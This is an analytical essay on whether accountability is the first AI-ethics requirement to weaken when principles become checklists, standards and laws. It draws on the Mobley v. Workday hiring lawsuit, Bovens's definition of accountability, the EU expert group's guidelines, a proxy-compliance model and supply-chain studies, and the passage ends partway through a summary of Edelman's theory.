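# Whether and why accountability is the first requirement to weaken when AI principles are put into practice

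## What accountability requires and how a requirement can weaken

AI principles are short public statements by governments, companies and international bodies about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of such statements at about 100 by late 2020, most of them from 2016 or later. Fairness, transparency, privacy and safety recur across them, and nearly all include accountability, which means, roughly, that someone will answer for what a system does.

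Before anyone can act on an AI principle, engineers, managers, standards bodies and legislators have to turn it into questions, controls, procedures or legal duties, a process called operationalization. Critics say that accountability is the first requirement to weaken in this process, and that the parts lost are those outsiders would use: independent audits, and a way to contest a decision and have it corrected. Other writers dispute the cause, and some dispute that accountability weakens first. Following the argument requires a clear idea of what accountability consists of, which a lawsuit now before a federal court in California helps show.

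### A rejected applicant

Derek Mobley has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT help desks and customer service since 2010. He is over forty and has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, a vendor of human-resources systems, and that all of them rejected him. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection in under an hour. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, mirrored those of the contract job he was already doing there.

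These allegations have not been proved. Judge Rita Lin summarised them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), but at that stage she had to take them as true. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson replied that the company's tools make no hiring decisions, look only at job qualifications, and leave customers in full control.

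Just to find out what happened to his Unum application, Mobley would have to learn whether a program scored it, what the score was, and what the employer did with it. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair, low, pending or unable to score. Workday described the tool this way in its answers to the plaintiffs, which Lin quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Employers can switch the tool on or off.

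To contest the decision, he would need much more, including information about other people. His age claim rests on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on a protected group, regardless of intent. He has to show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity. No applicant can do that from his own rejection e-mails. To get compensation, he also needs a defendant who is legally answerable and a court that can order payment.

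More than three years into the case, most of this is still in dispute. Over 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), arguing that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday also noted that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data from pre-trial disclosure contains no ages. It further noted that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. Workday offers this last point as a defence, but it also means that applicants cannot tell from the outcome whether there is anything to contest. Lin will hear the motion on 9 March 2027.

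Even if records are found, they may not be enough. In January 2026, HR Dive reported, Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts read the statute the same way. Under that reading, an older applicant could lose even after proving the disparity.

A second lawsuit seeks the information directly. In Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, two job seekers allege that the vendor Eightfold collects information about applicants without their knowledge and scores them from 0 to 5 for potential employers. They argue, as Fortune (2026) explained it, that such a score resembles a credit report, so applicants have a right to see and correct what the company holds on them. They do not have to prove discrimination to win that right. It would not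 give anyone a job or damages, but it would give applicants information, which was the first thing Mobley lacked.

### Bovens's definition

Much writing on algorithmic accountability borrows its definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

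The parties in Mobley's case disagree even about who the actor is. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. The employers may have relied on a score without knowing how it worked, and two different companies built the three features at issue. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot work out whom to hold accountable for it. At a hearing, Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it have no idea. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that nobody would then be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be.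 Lin therefore let federal claims go forward on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates.

The forum here is the court, and it became one only because Mobley sued. The company likewise has a duty to explain itself as a defendant in that lawsuit. A rejection e-mail sent in the middle of the night tells the applicant the outcome but doesn't justify it, and Bovens insists on justification. The company has faced questions in writing and at hearings. As for judgement, Lin has ruled on whether the claims may proceed and who may join them, but not on whether anyone discriminated.

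Under Bovens's definition, the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely handing over information. A sanction need not actually follow, and it need not be formal or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations may still hold someone to account if a parliament backs those recommendations. By this standard, Workday is already accountable to the court, although Mobley has received nothing and may never receive anything.

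Bovens's definition requires that the actor can face consequences, but it does not require any remedy for the victim. A fine paid to the treasury would satisfy every element of the definition and give Mobley nothing. Redress, meaning a way for a harmed person to contest a decision and have the harm corrected or compensated, is a separate requirement, and a text can drop it while keeping accountability in Bovens's sense.

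The definition also excludes several things that are often called accountability. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself, because publishing information to everyone puts no particular body in a position to ask questions. Consulting stakeholders beforehand is participation, since accounting for conduct happens afterwards. Another Bovens paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can call the organisation to account. A company that writes "we are accountable for our AI" is claiming the virtue, but the question of what has weakened concerns the mechanism, which may not exist.

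### Inside and outside the organisation

Under Bovens's definition, the forum can be a superior as well as an outsider. An engineer who must justify a model to a manager who can stop its release is fully accountable in this sense. A duty to answer to the public can therefore become a duty to answer to a company's leadership and still count as accountability.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) give grounds for treating such a move as a loss in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They read Bovens as leaving four questions to whoever designs an arrangement: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Drawing on moral philosophy to help answer them, they argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action almost always deserve a place in the forum, in person or through representatives, with the power to demand explanations. If they are right, an arrangement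 that gives rejected applicants no standing is defective, however rigorous its internal reviews. The argument is moral and does not follow from the definition, so someone who thinks only good outcomes matter could reject it.

Internal accountability covers the duties people owe inside an organisation, through measures such as named owners, sign-offs and internal reviews. External accountability covers duties to people outside the organisation who can check, contest or sanction what it does. A system or organisation is auditable if it has the logs, records and access that make an audit possible. In an independent audit, a party that the organisation does not control examines the system or organisation against stated criteria.

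An organisation can have strong internal accountability and auditability without offering independent audit or redress. Suppose a hiring-software vendor names an executive for every model, requires two signatures before release, and logs each score with the model version and the customer's settings. An auditor could reconstruct any rejection in an afternoon. But the vendor's contracts give outsiders no access, no law requires an outside audit, and rejected applicants get a message from an address that accepts no replies. The logs are still useful, because if a court or regulator ever investigates, whether it can find anything out will depend on them, as the missing ages in Mobley's case suggest.

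The wording of principles makes it easy to confuse a system that can be audited with one that has been. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, lists both auditability and accessible redress under accountability. According to the fuller text reproduced in PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, systems affecting fundamental rights should be "open to independent auditing", a condition a system can meet without ever being audited.

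The word "independent" also needs scrutiny. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual classification, in which a company performs a first-party audit on its own products, a party to a contract or someone it hires performs a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body performs a third-party audit. But some people call a consultant "third party" even when the company being examined chooses and pays the consultant and decides what the public may read. Raji and colleagues prefer to reserve "external oversight" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the audit target. They also note that the journalists, academics and campaigners who exposed many of the best-known failures were not conducting audits in the conventional sense. A count that looks only for the word "audit" could therefore miss their work.

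### From statement to practice

AI principles are usually put into practice in stages. The first is a public statement of principles, and the second is a checklist or toolkit for development teams. A standards body may then write a technical standard, or a company may write its own policy, and a legislature may pass a law. The last stage is what people do at work, which can fall short of all these documents or occasionally exceed them. In Europe, the expert group published guidelines in April 2019 and a final self-assessment checklist in July 2020, after a pilot of about five months.

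Different kinds of documents have different readers and often different authors. A public statement can promise redress in a sentence. A checklist is for people who build models, and they may have no authority over complaints. Unlike a statement or a checklist, a law can create a forum and give outsiders the right to use it.

The steps do not always come in that order. In data protection, as Percy and colleagues recount, fifteen years separated the 1980 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from the European directive of 1995. In AI, only two years separated the OECD's 2019 principles from the European Commission's 2021 draft law. When drafting moves that fast, checklists, standards and bills are written at the same time, and a later document may not be based on an earlier one. Accountability may also have been missing from the original statement, in which case its absence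 from a later checklist is not a weakening. Percy and colleagues quote a 2019 report by the research institute AI Now, which found that the vast majority of that year's ethics statements contained very little about accountability or enforcement.

### Four ways to weaken a requirement

One example of an accountability requirement is that *a rejected applicant can demand reasons from the employer and have someone outside the hiring team reconsider the decision.* This requirement can weaken in four ways.

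| What happens to the duty | What the next document contains |
|---|---|
| Omission | A checklist with no question about reconsideration |
| Narrowing | A right for those applicants whom software rejected with no human involved |
| Making it optional | "Consider offering applicants a way to request reconsideration" |
| Turning it inward | A manager reviews a sample of rejections each quarter and reports to the head of personnel |

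The last is the hardest to spot because the text often becomes longer and more exact as it happens. Raji and colleagues found something close to it in American and European policies that prescribed in detail what an algorithmic audit or impact assessment must contain, but assumed that the company would carry it out. A reader who counts pages or controls would call that progress, and for some purposes it is. The quarterly review might catch more bad rejections than a complaints procedure that hardly anyone uses, but the applicant cannot start it.

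Narrowing a duty may not weaken accountability either. A limited right that a court will enforce may be worth more to Mobley than a sweeping promise he cannot invoke, so a fair comparison has to record a duty's scope separately from its force. Optional accountability can also have some force. Bovens allows that the obligation to give an account can be informal or self-imposed, and cites voluntary audits as an example. A company that volunteers for an audit every year is under some pressure to continue if its customers would notice it stopping. But it can still stop, and the applicant has no say in that decision.

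### What "first" would mean

Most of the evidence offered for the claim that accountability weakens first does not show the order in which principles weaken. To test the claim, an investigator would need successive versions of the same text, or at least texts in which one demonstrably revises another, because comparing one company's principles with another company's checklist shows only how the companies differ. The investigator would also have to code every principle by the same rules, since reading only the accountability passages may reveal losses but cannot show whether privacy or fairness weakened more. The coders would need to agree in advance on how to measure loss.

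The result can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose coders score two drafts of an imaginary code, giving 3 points to a mandatory duty to outsiders, 2 to a mandatory duty that is narrow or internal, 1 to a suggestion and 0 to silence. Their scores are as follows.

| Requirement | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redress | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent audit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Named internal owner | 2 | 2 | 0 |
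| Accountability (mean of the three above) | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Transparency: explanation to users | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the same two drafts, transparency has lost more than accountability if the coders treat accountability as a single principle, but redress has lost the most of anything in the code if they separate accountability into its parts. Neither redress nor transparency weakened earlier, because both weakened in the same revision. Anyone who says that accountability weakens first therefore has to specify which part of it they mean, and whether "first" means earliest or most.

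### Where the explanations part

There are four competing positions on whether and why accountability weakens first. The first is that organisations remove the requirements that would let somebody else bind them and keep the ones they can accept. The second is that motive hardly matters, because a checklist consists of questions a team can answer about its own work, and accountability, as a relation between two parties, does not fit into it. The third is that accountability duties left the ethics documents because legislators, courts and regulators took them up. The fourth is that the premise is wrong, because other principles weakened as early or as badly, or because internal accountability did rather well.

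They disagree on questions that evidence can reach:

- Was the requirement in the earlier text at all, in terms that an outsider could have used?
- Who revised the text, and would the requirement have bound them? Deletions by drafters with nothing to lose would count against the explanation from self-interest.
- What happens to duties that would bind a company but fit a checklist easily, such as "publish the auditor's report"? If self-interest drives the losses, these should disappear along with redress; if the format does, they should survive.
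- When a duty vanishes from a checklist, does an equivalent turn up in a statute or a standard, and can the same people invoke it?
- Did fairness, privacy or environmental commitments lose as much in the same revision?

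## The view that organisations remove what would bind them

People who attribute the weakening of requirements to self-interest start from what each requirement costs the company. For a vendor of hiring software writing its own AI policy, a fairness test might occupy an engineer for a week or two, and documentation takes longer. The company can budget for both, choose the measure of fairness, and decide who reads the result. But if it lets rejected applicants contest a score, its costs depend on how many complain and how many are right.

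A further risk is that an independent auditor may find that the tool ranks older applicants lower, and a plaintiff's lawyer can then ask for the finding. In Mobley's lawsuit, a published outside audit might have supplied the evidence that Workday says is missing, or it might have shown that Workday was right. Because no company can know the result in advance, a cautious lawyer would advise against commissioning an audit that will be published.

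An organisation can weaken accountability without anyone planning it. As a draft policy goes round the departments, the legal team removes whatever creates liability, and nobody involved represents the applicants. The contrast with fairness tests is only partial, because courts can also order a company to hand over its internal test results, so a company that thought only about liability would avoid recording those too. The argument is strongest for duties that an outsider can trigger, because the company cannot schedule, limit or cancel them.

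### Ethics in place of rules

In 2019 the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi named several ways of misusing ethics. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, restates three of them. Ethics shopping is mixing and matching principles from different sources to justify what an organisation already does. Ethics bluewashing, the digital version of greenwashing, is making unsubstantiated claims to look more ethical than one is. Ethics lobbying is exploiting ethics to delay or avoid good and necessary legislation.

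These practices would leave different evidence. A company that shops for principles can choose guidelines that never mentioned appeals, so its own text never contains an appeals clause to remove. A company that bluewashes has every reason to keep the most impressive accountability language it can find, and accountability weakens only in its conduct. Lobbying changes or prevents statutes. Counting clauses in ethics documents would therefore miss much of what Floridi described.

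Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, made the broader charge that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation". One of his examples is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

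Wagner's other main example is a public body, the European Commission, which had announced that it would develop AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented. He argued that restating them as ethics turns them into "potential" rights, which nobody can claim and whose violation opens no legal recourse. The Commission had threatened stricter regulation without saying when, so violations would probably have to be frequent and widely publicised before it acted.

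He proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, including a mechanism for external independent oversight and a guarantee that ethics will not substitute for fundamental or human rights. None of the six requires a remedy for the person harmed, although a framework that did not replace legal rights would also preserve existing remedies.

Later events count partly against Wagner's fear that ethics would replace regulation. The European Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, so this did not happen in Europe. Ethics may still have delayed regulation, as a member of the Commission's own expert group alleged.

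### Inside the EU expert group

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the 52 experts who worked on the Commission's guidelines. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He counted 23 members of the expert group from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four of the 52 were philosophers.

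Metzinger's complaint rests mainly on one episode. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were to define "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, they held several workshops and listed research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. The group's chair, a former Nokia executive, then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed (*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, 2022).

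The draft published in December 2018 called these uses "critical concerns". The Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI* reports that a Microsoft official praised that choice in a public comment. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who sat in the group for the trade association DigitalEurope, replied that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted toward industry. But Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared.

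Testimony from inside a drafting group is rare, and here two members agree that the industry members pushed for the deletions. Those deletions removed prohibitions, while auditability and accessible redress stayed in the final guidelines. Metzinger's slides even list "auditability" among the words the guidelines used to gloss over the harder problem of explaining what a system does. For a company that sells facial recognition, a ban is worse than an appeals procedure. Metzinger's evidence supports the idea that companies cut what would bind them, but it counts against the idea that accountability goes first.

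Both industry and academics threatened to walk out. Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to do so over a section on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness, which then shrank to a footnote. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stambolieva and Christiaens, 2024) interprets the guidelines differently, as an attempt to reconcile ethical and economic demands. Such an attempt could produce a vague text even if nobody involved wanted to delay a law.

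### Proxy compliance

Companies can also comply with the exact wording of a text while doing little about the harm it concerns. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a game theory model to explain how. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, such as an employer buying hiring software, and a regulator can penalise the vendor when there is usable evidence of harm. The vendor decides separately how auditable to make the system and how much to spend on reducing harm.

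1. The employer buys only if the system reaches a minimum level of auditability, which Burnat and Davidson call the procurement floor.
2. The vendor stops exactly at the floor. Going higher wins no extra sales, costs money and makes penalties more likely.
3. The employer builds the software into its daily work, and leaving becomes expensive. Its threats to switch or claim compensation lose force, so evidence of a fault is worth less to it and it monitors less.
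4. Less monitoring produces less evidence, and the penalties the vendor can expect fall.
5. The vendor spends on reducing harm only as much as those expected penalties justify, so it now spends less.

The vendor's expected penalty is *F* × *q* × (*p* + *Δ*), where *F* is the scale of the penalty, *q* is the probability of harm, *p* is the chance that the vendor's own auditability and the employer's monitoring yield evidence, and *Δ* is the added exposure from independent audit. Auditability and independent audit are separate in the model because the vendor can keep *p* low but has no such control over *Δ*.

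In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and the floor is 0.2.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Harm reduction | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

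The vendor's auditability is the same in every row, so a buyer who checked only the documents could not tell the settings apart. In the last row, most of the reduction in harm comes from audit. With these numbers, an audit exposure of about 0.42 would remove all the harm even at the highest switching cost.

In the first row, going slightly above the floor would cost the vendor 0.20 in direct expense and about 0.29 in added expected penalties for each unit of extra auditability. It would stop at the floor even if keeping records were free.

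Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Their model also takes the floor as given, so it explains why a vendor does no more than meet a weak requirement, but not who made the requirement weak. The vendor's payoff rises as the floor drops, provided customers still buy, so a further inference is that the vendor has a reason to lobby for a lower floor. Burnat and Davidson add that audits can become ceremonial, adopted to look rigorous, and such audits add little to *Δ*.

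### From motive to cause

A company can have good reason to want a clause removed without having caused its removal. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) that large technology companies lobbied for companies to assess their own high-risk systems while the Commission was first drafting the AI Act. Burnat and Davidson note that the Act does allow internal control for relevant classes of such systems. This is consistent with the lobbying having influenced the rule, but legislators who doubted that there were enough qualified auditors could have reached the same rule without it.

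It is easier to show that companies had access to rule-making than that they changed the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that when the Commission organised a code of practice for the largest AI models, their developers got dedicated workshops with the chairs. The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) makes a similar complaint about European standards committees. Google, by contrast, complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers in the work on the code.

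When a company revises its own principles, the change is clearly its own decision. In its 2018 *AI Principles*, Google promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". The 2025 version refers instead to "human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The same revision removed commitments on weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). But the 2018 promise never specified where to send an appeal, so dropping it removed little that had bound Google. A defender of the self-interest view can answer that an employee, a journalist or a consumer regulator may quote even a vague public promise against the company.

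Companies sometimes ask for outside testing, which is a harder problem for the view. In February 2019 Microsoft lobbied for a bill in Washington state that would have required facial recognition vendors to let outsiders test their software. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Amazon wanted changes to that clause. But by April Microsoft was testifying against a stricter version, which required an independent party to confirm, before deployment, that the software worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft's representative said this "would effectively ban" the technology. The bill stalled.

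The law passed in 2020 barred government agencies from using software that outsiders could not test across different groups. Quartz reported that a Microsoft employee wrote it. According to The Next Web (2020), Microsoft's president said testing would help convince customers. The company had asked for auditability but opposed an independent audit that could keep its product off the market. This largely fits the self-interest view, but the right to test still had some value, and Amazon's objections show that companies' interests differ.

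Some businesses profit from audits. Mökander and colleagues list PwC, Deloitte and a start-up among the organisations developing tools to help clients verify claims about their systems. Floridi told EUobserver in 2020 that he was dealing with major companies hoping to "make a lot of money" from auditing AI. Those firms gain from a rule that requires audits, but they have less reason to want one that stops clients from choosing their auditor.

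*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites a survey in which governments and companies together wrote 48 per cent of the documents, in roughly equal shares, and academic institutions wrote 12.5 per cent. Companies therefore wrote only about a quarter, which is another difficulty for this view. If texts by universities and public bodies omit redress as often as company texts do, companies' fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation.

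Defenders of the view reply that companies can have a stake in a document even when its authors work elsewhere. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil-society members in the EU expert group belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Floridi had such ties and said that his funders had no influence on his work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for posts it pays for.

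Public bodies also have an interest in how binding the rules are. Corrêa and colleagues list Brazilian agencies that use AI to predict irregularities in social benefits and to recognise faces, and a right to contest such decisions would bind those agencies. Governments also want investment. Metzinger called the ethics debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy" in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

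These replies have some force, but if every author has an interest in weak accountability, no text can count against the theory. The Commission's record is also mixed. Its 2020 White Paper on AI proposed checking high-risk products before sale. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and a fellow ethicist called this the White Paper's strongest proposal, but they also called the group's ethicists a fig leaf.

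Indifference can also look like self-interest from outside. Corrêa and colleagues quote an answer on accountability from interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups: "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". A developer who thinks like that will leave out redress without weighing the risk of a lawsuit.

### What the view predicts

If organisations weaken AI principles out of self-interest, the losses should fall on the clauses that outsiders can enforce, while named owners, logs and internal reviews survive. The deleted red lines suggest that this applies to every principle, so a firm ban or a strict privacy right should be as vulnerable as an appeals procedure. Accountability would weaken most only because more of its clauses give outsiders some power.

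A second test is when accountability clauses weaken and when they return. If the view is right, a clause should weaken only after the affected companies lobby, and it should last longer in texts whose writers it would not bind. Once removed, it should return only when a court, a legislature, a large customer or the press makes leaving it out worse for the organisation than restoring it. If a company restored a right of appeal when nobody was pressing for it, that would be evidence against the view.

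## The view that checklists cannot hold a relation between parties

A company can lose accountability from its principles even when everyone there wants to keep it. Suppose the managers of a hiring-software vendor sincerely believe that rejected applicants should be able to appeal, and they ask a product team to turn this principle into a checklist. The team can test whether the model ranks older applicants lower, record where the training data came from, and log every score. It cannot create a court or an ombudsman, make an auditor independent of the company that pays both the auditor and the team, or even order the vendor's customer, the employer, to reread an application. The team will therefore drop the requirements it cannot meet alone, or replace them with tasks it can complete.

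| Requirement in the principle | Who has to act besides the team | What the team can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected applicant can have the decision reconsidered | A manager at the employer, or a tribunal | Add a feedback form |
| An independent auditor examines the system | An auditor the company does not control, and executives who grant access | Keep logs and run its own tests |
| A harmed applicant receives compensation | A court, or someone with a budget | Record the complaint and fix the next version |
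| The tool does not disadvantage older applicants | Nobody, for a first test | Compare scores by age and retrain the model |

Everything in the right-hand column is real work, but only the fairness work comes close to meeting the original requirement. In the other rows, nobody has to answer to the applicant. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs two parties, and a checklist usually involves only the team that fills it in.

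### The comparison with medicine

Many AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned against expecting them to work as well for software as for medicine. He argued that AI development lacks four conditions that medicine meets:

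- Common aims and fiduciary duties. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. Technology companies owe theirs mainly to shareholders.
- Professional history and norms. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and the profession has revised its standards since, often after scandals. AI developers come from many fields and share no comparable account of what a good developer does.
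- Proven methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees and professional boards have spent decades turning medical principles into working rules. Methods for building values into software have mostly stayed in universities.
- Legal and professional accountability. A patient can sue for malpractice, and a doctor can lose the licence to practise. The main professional associations for software engineers can expel a member, but that person can usually go on working, because the job seldom requires a licence.

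The comparison suggests that a medical code can include little about redress because courts and medical boards already provide it. Writers of AI principles borrowed the wording without having such institutions to rely on. A checklist may therefore lack a way to appeal because the principle behind it never had an institution that could provide one.

Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis covering other professions, which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

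This argument explains why AI principles are weak in general better than it explains why accountability would weaken first. A lack of shared aims, professional norms or proven methods would weaken fairness and privacy too. Mittelstadt also did not rule out commercial motives. He found it "difficult to dismiss" the charge that companies publish principles to delay regulation, and he expected them to discard ethical considerations that conflicted with profit.

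### Nissenbaum's four barriers

A checklist item works only if someone knows the answer and can act on it. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave four reasons why there may be no such person when software causes harm. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues restated them for machine learning in 2022.

One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also described. In 1996 it arose because different teams wrote different parts of a program, which then ran on other people's software and hardware. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, select a model and monitor the results. Many developers also start from another company's model, which many people helped build.

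Another is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard that nobody could have prevented. In 1996 this was often an excuse, but it is more plausible for a statistical system, which will always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a program that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. In 10,000 scans, it would get about 600 wrong. The developers could truthfully report that it had met its target, and nobody would be obliged to explain the errors to those patients.

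The same example illustrates the barrier that Nissenbaum called "the computer as scapegoat". People blame the machine, which cannot bear moral blame, and stop looking for the people who chose the target. Describing an error rate as guaranteed makes this easier, because it makes a rate that someone decided to accept look like a fixed property of the system.

The remaining barrier, ownership without liability, is harder to describe as innocent. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that some vendors invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. A development team may be unable to change those terms, but its employer wrote them. This barrier therefore supports the self-interest explanation at least as well as it supports the format explanation.

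Cooper and colleagues do not think the barriers are permanent. They point out that researchers could have dismissed unfair results as bugs or blamed them on the mathematics, but instead demanded that developers correct them. Much of the later work was on training methods that cope with biased data. This is some evidence for the format explanation, since developers took up the part of the problem they could solve by writing code.

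### Responsibility along the supply chain

Most AI products combine parts from several organisations. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build such parts at companies, universities and open-source projects, to learn how they respond to questions in responsible-AI guidelines about how their systems might cause harm. Most often, the interviewees acknowledged that harm was possible but treated dealing with it as someone else's job.

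Widder and Nafus's explanation centres on modularity, the practice, standard since the 1970s, of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. They argue that modularity also teaches programmers to see the people who use the other parts, or are harmed by them, as outside their own task.

Someone far from the final user compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipe becomes a gun barrel. He did not know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". Closer to the user, an engineer building translation demos from existing components said that he was not fully responsible for the framework he had used, and that final responsibility for the service lay with the client who deployed it. Closer still, a technical lead making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad to have programme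 managers between him and the customers, but he also worried about depending on Facebook's platform.

To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to be stating facts rather than making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be of interest. Similarly, in earlier interviews reported in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers who were committed to preventing harm still passed the main responsibility to their users.

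Checklists fit this division of labour badly. One interviewee filled out a privacy questionnaire for his team but found it hard because some questions, such as how the storage was secured, were matters for IT support. Another, who worked on a body scanner, felt he lacked the authority to answer many of the questions because they concerned the product and the business. Some teams gave the forms to contractors. An engineer who lacks the authority to describe his own company's business probably can't promise an appeal on behalf of a customer either.

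Bias and privacy got more attention. According to Widder and Nafus, an issue got attention when the public cared about it and a team could contain it within a piece of work. Nearly half the interviewees mentioned privacy laws or similar rules. The law had given teams a reason to do the privacy work, so even in this study the format did not decide everything. Widder and Nafus also list profit among the causes. One interviewee feared that raising ethics with every customer would drive customers away. The study interviewed 27 people, recruited partly through existing contacts, so it can show how developers reason but not how common each attitude is.

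The organisation at the end of the chain may know no more than its suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: a supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several components interact. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each participant plausibly blame another. Every company in such a chain could complete its own checklist honestly, and a rejected applicant could still have nowhere to appeal.

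Sources disagree about how far this can be repaired. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains among the conditions under which accountability "cannot be achieved". Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm back to a reused model as a solvable technical problem. They also propose avoiding the problem through strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm must compensate the victim even if nobody proves that it was at fault. A development team cannot impose that rule, though a legislature or a court can.

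### Edelman on civil rights law

Legal duties can turn inward too. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without spelling out everything an employer had to do. Edelman (2016) set out the full theory in the book *Working Law*. It runs in steps:

1. Legislators pass an ambiguous law, and employers need to know what will count as obeying it.
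2. Personnel managers and lawyers offer answers, such as written policies and internal grievance procedures.
3. Other employers copy the answers that look legitimate, and these become the normal way to comply.
4. Managers run the procedures with ordinary management aims in mind, so a complaint about rights may become a personnel problem to smooth over.
5. Judges start to accept the procedures as evidence that the employer has complied, often without checking whether they work.

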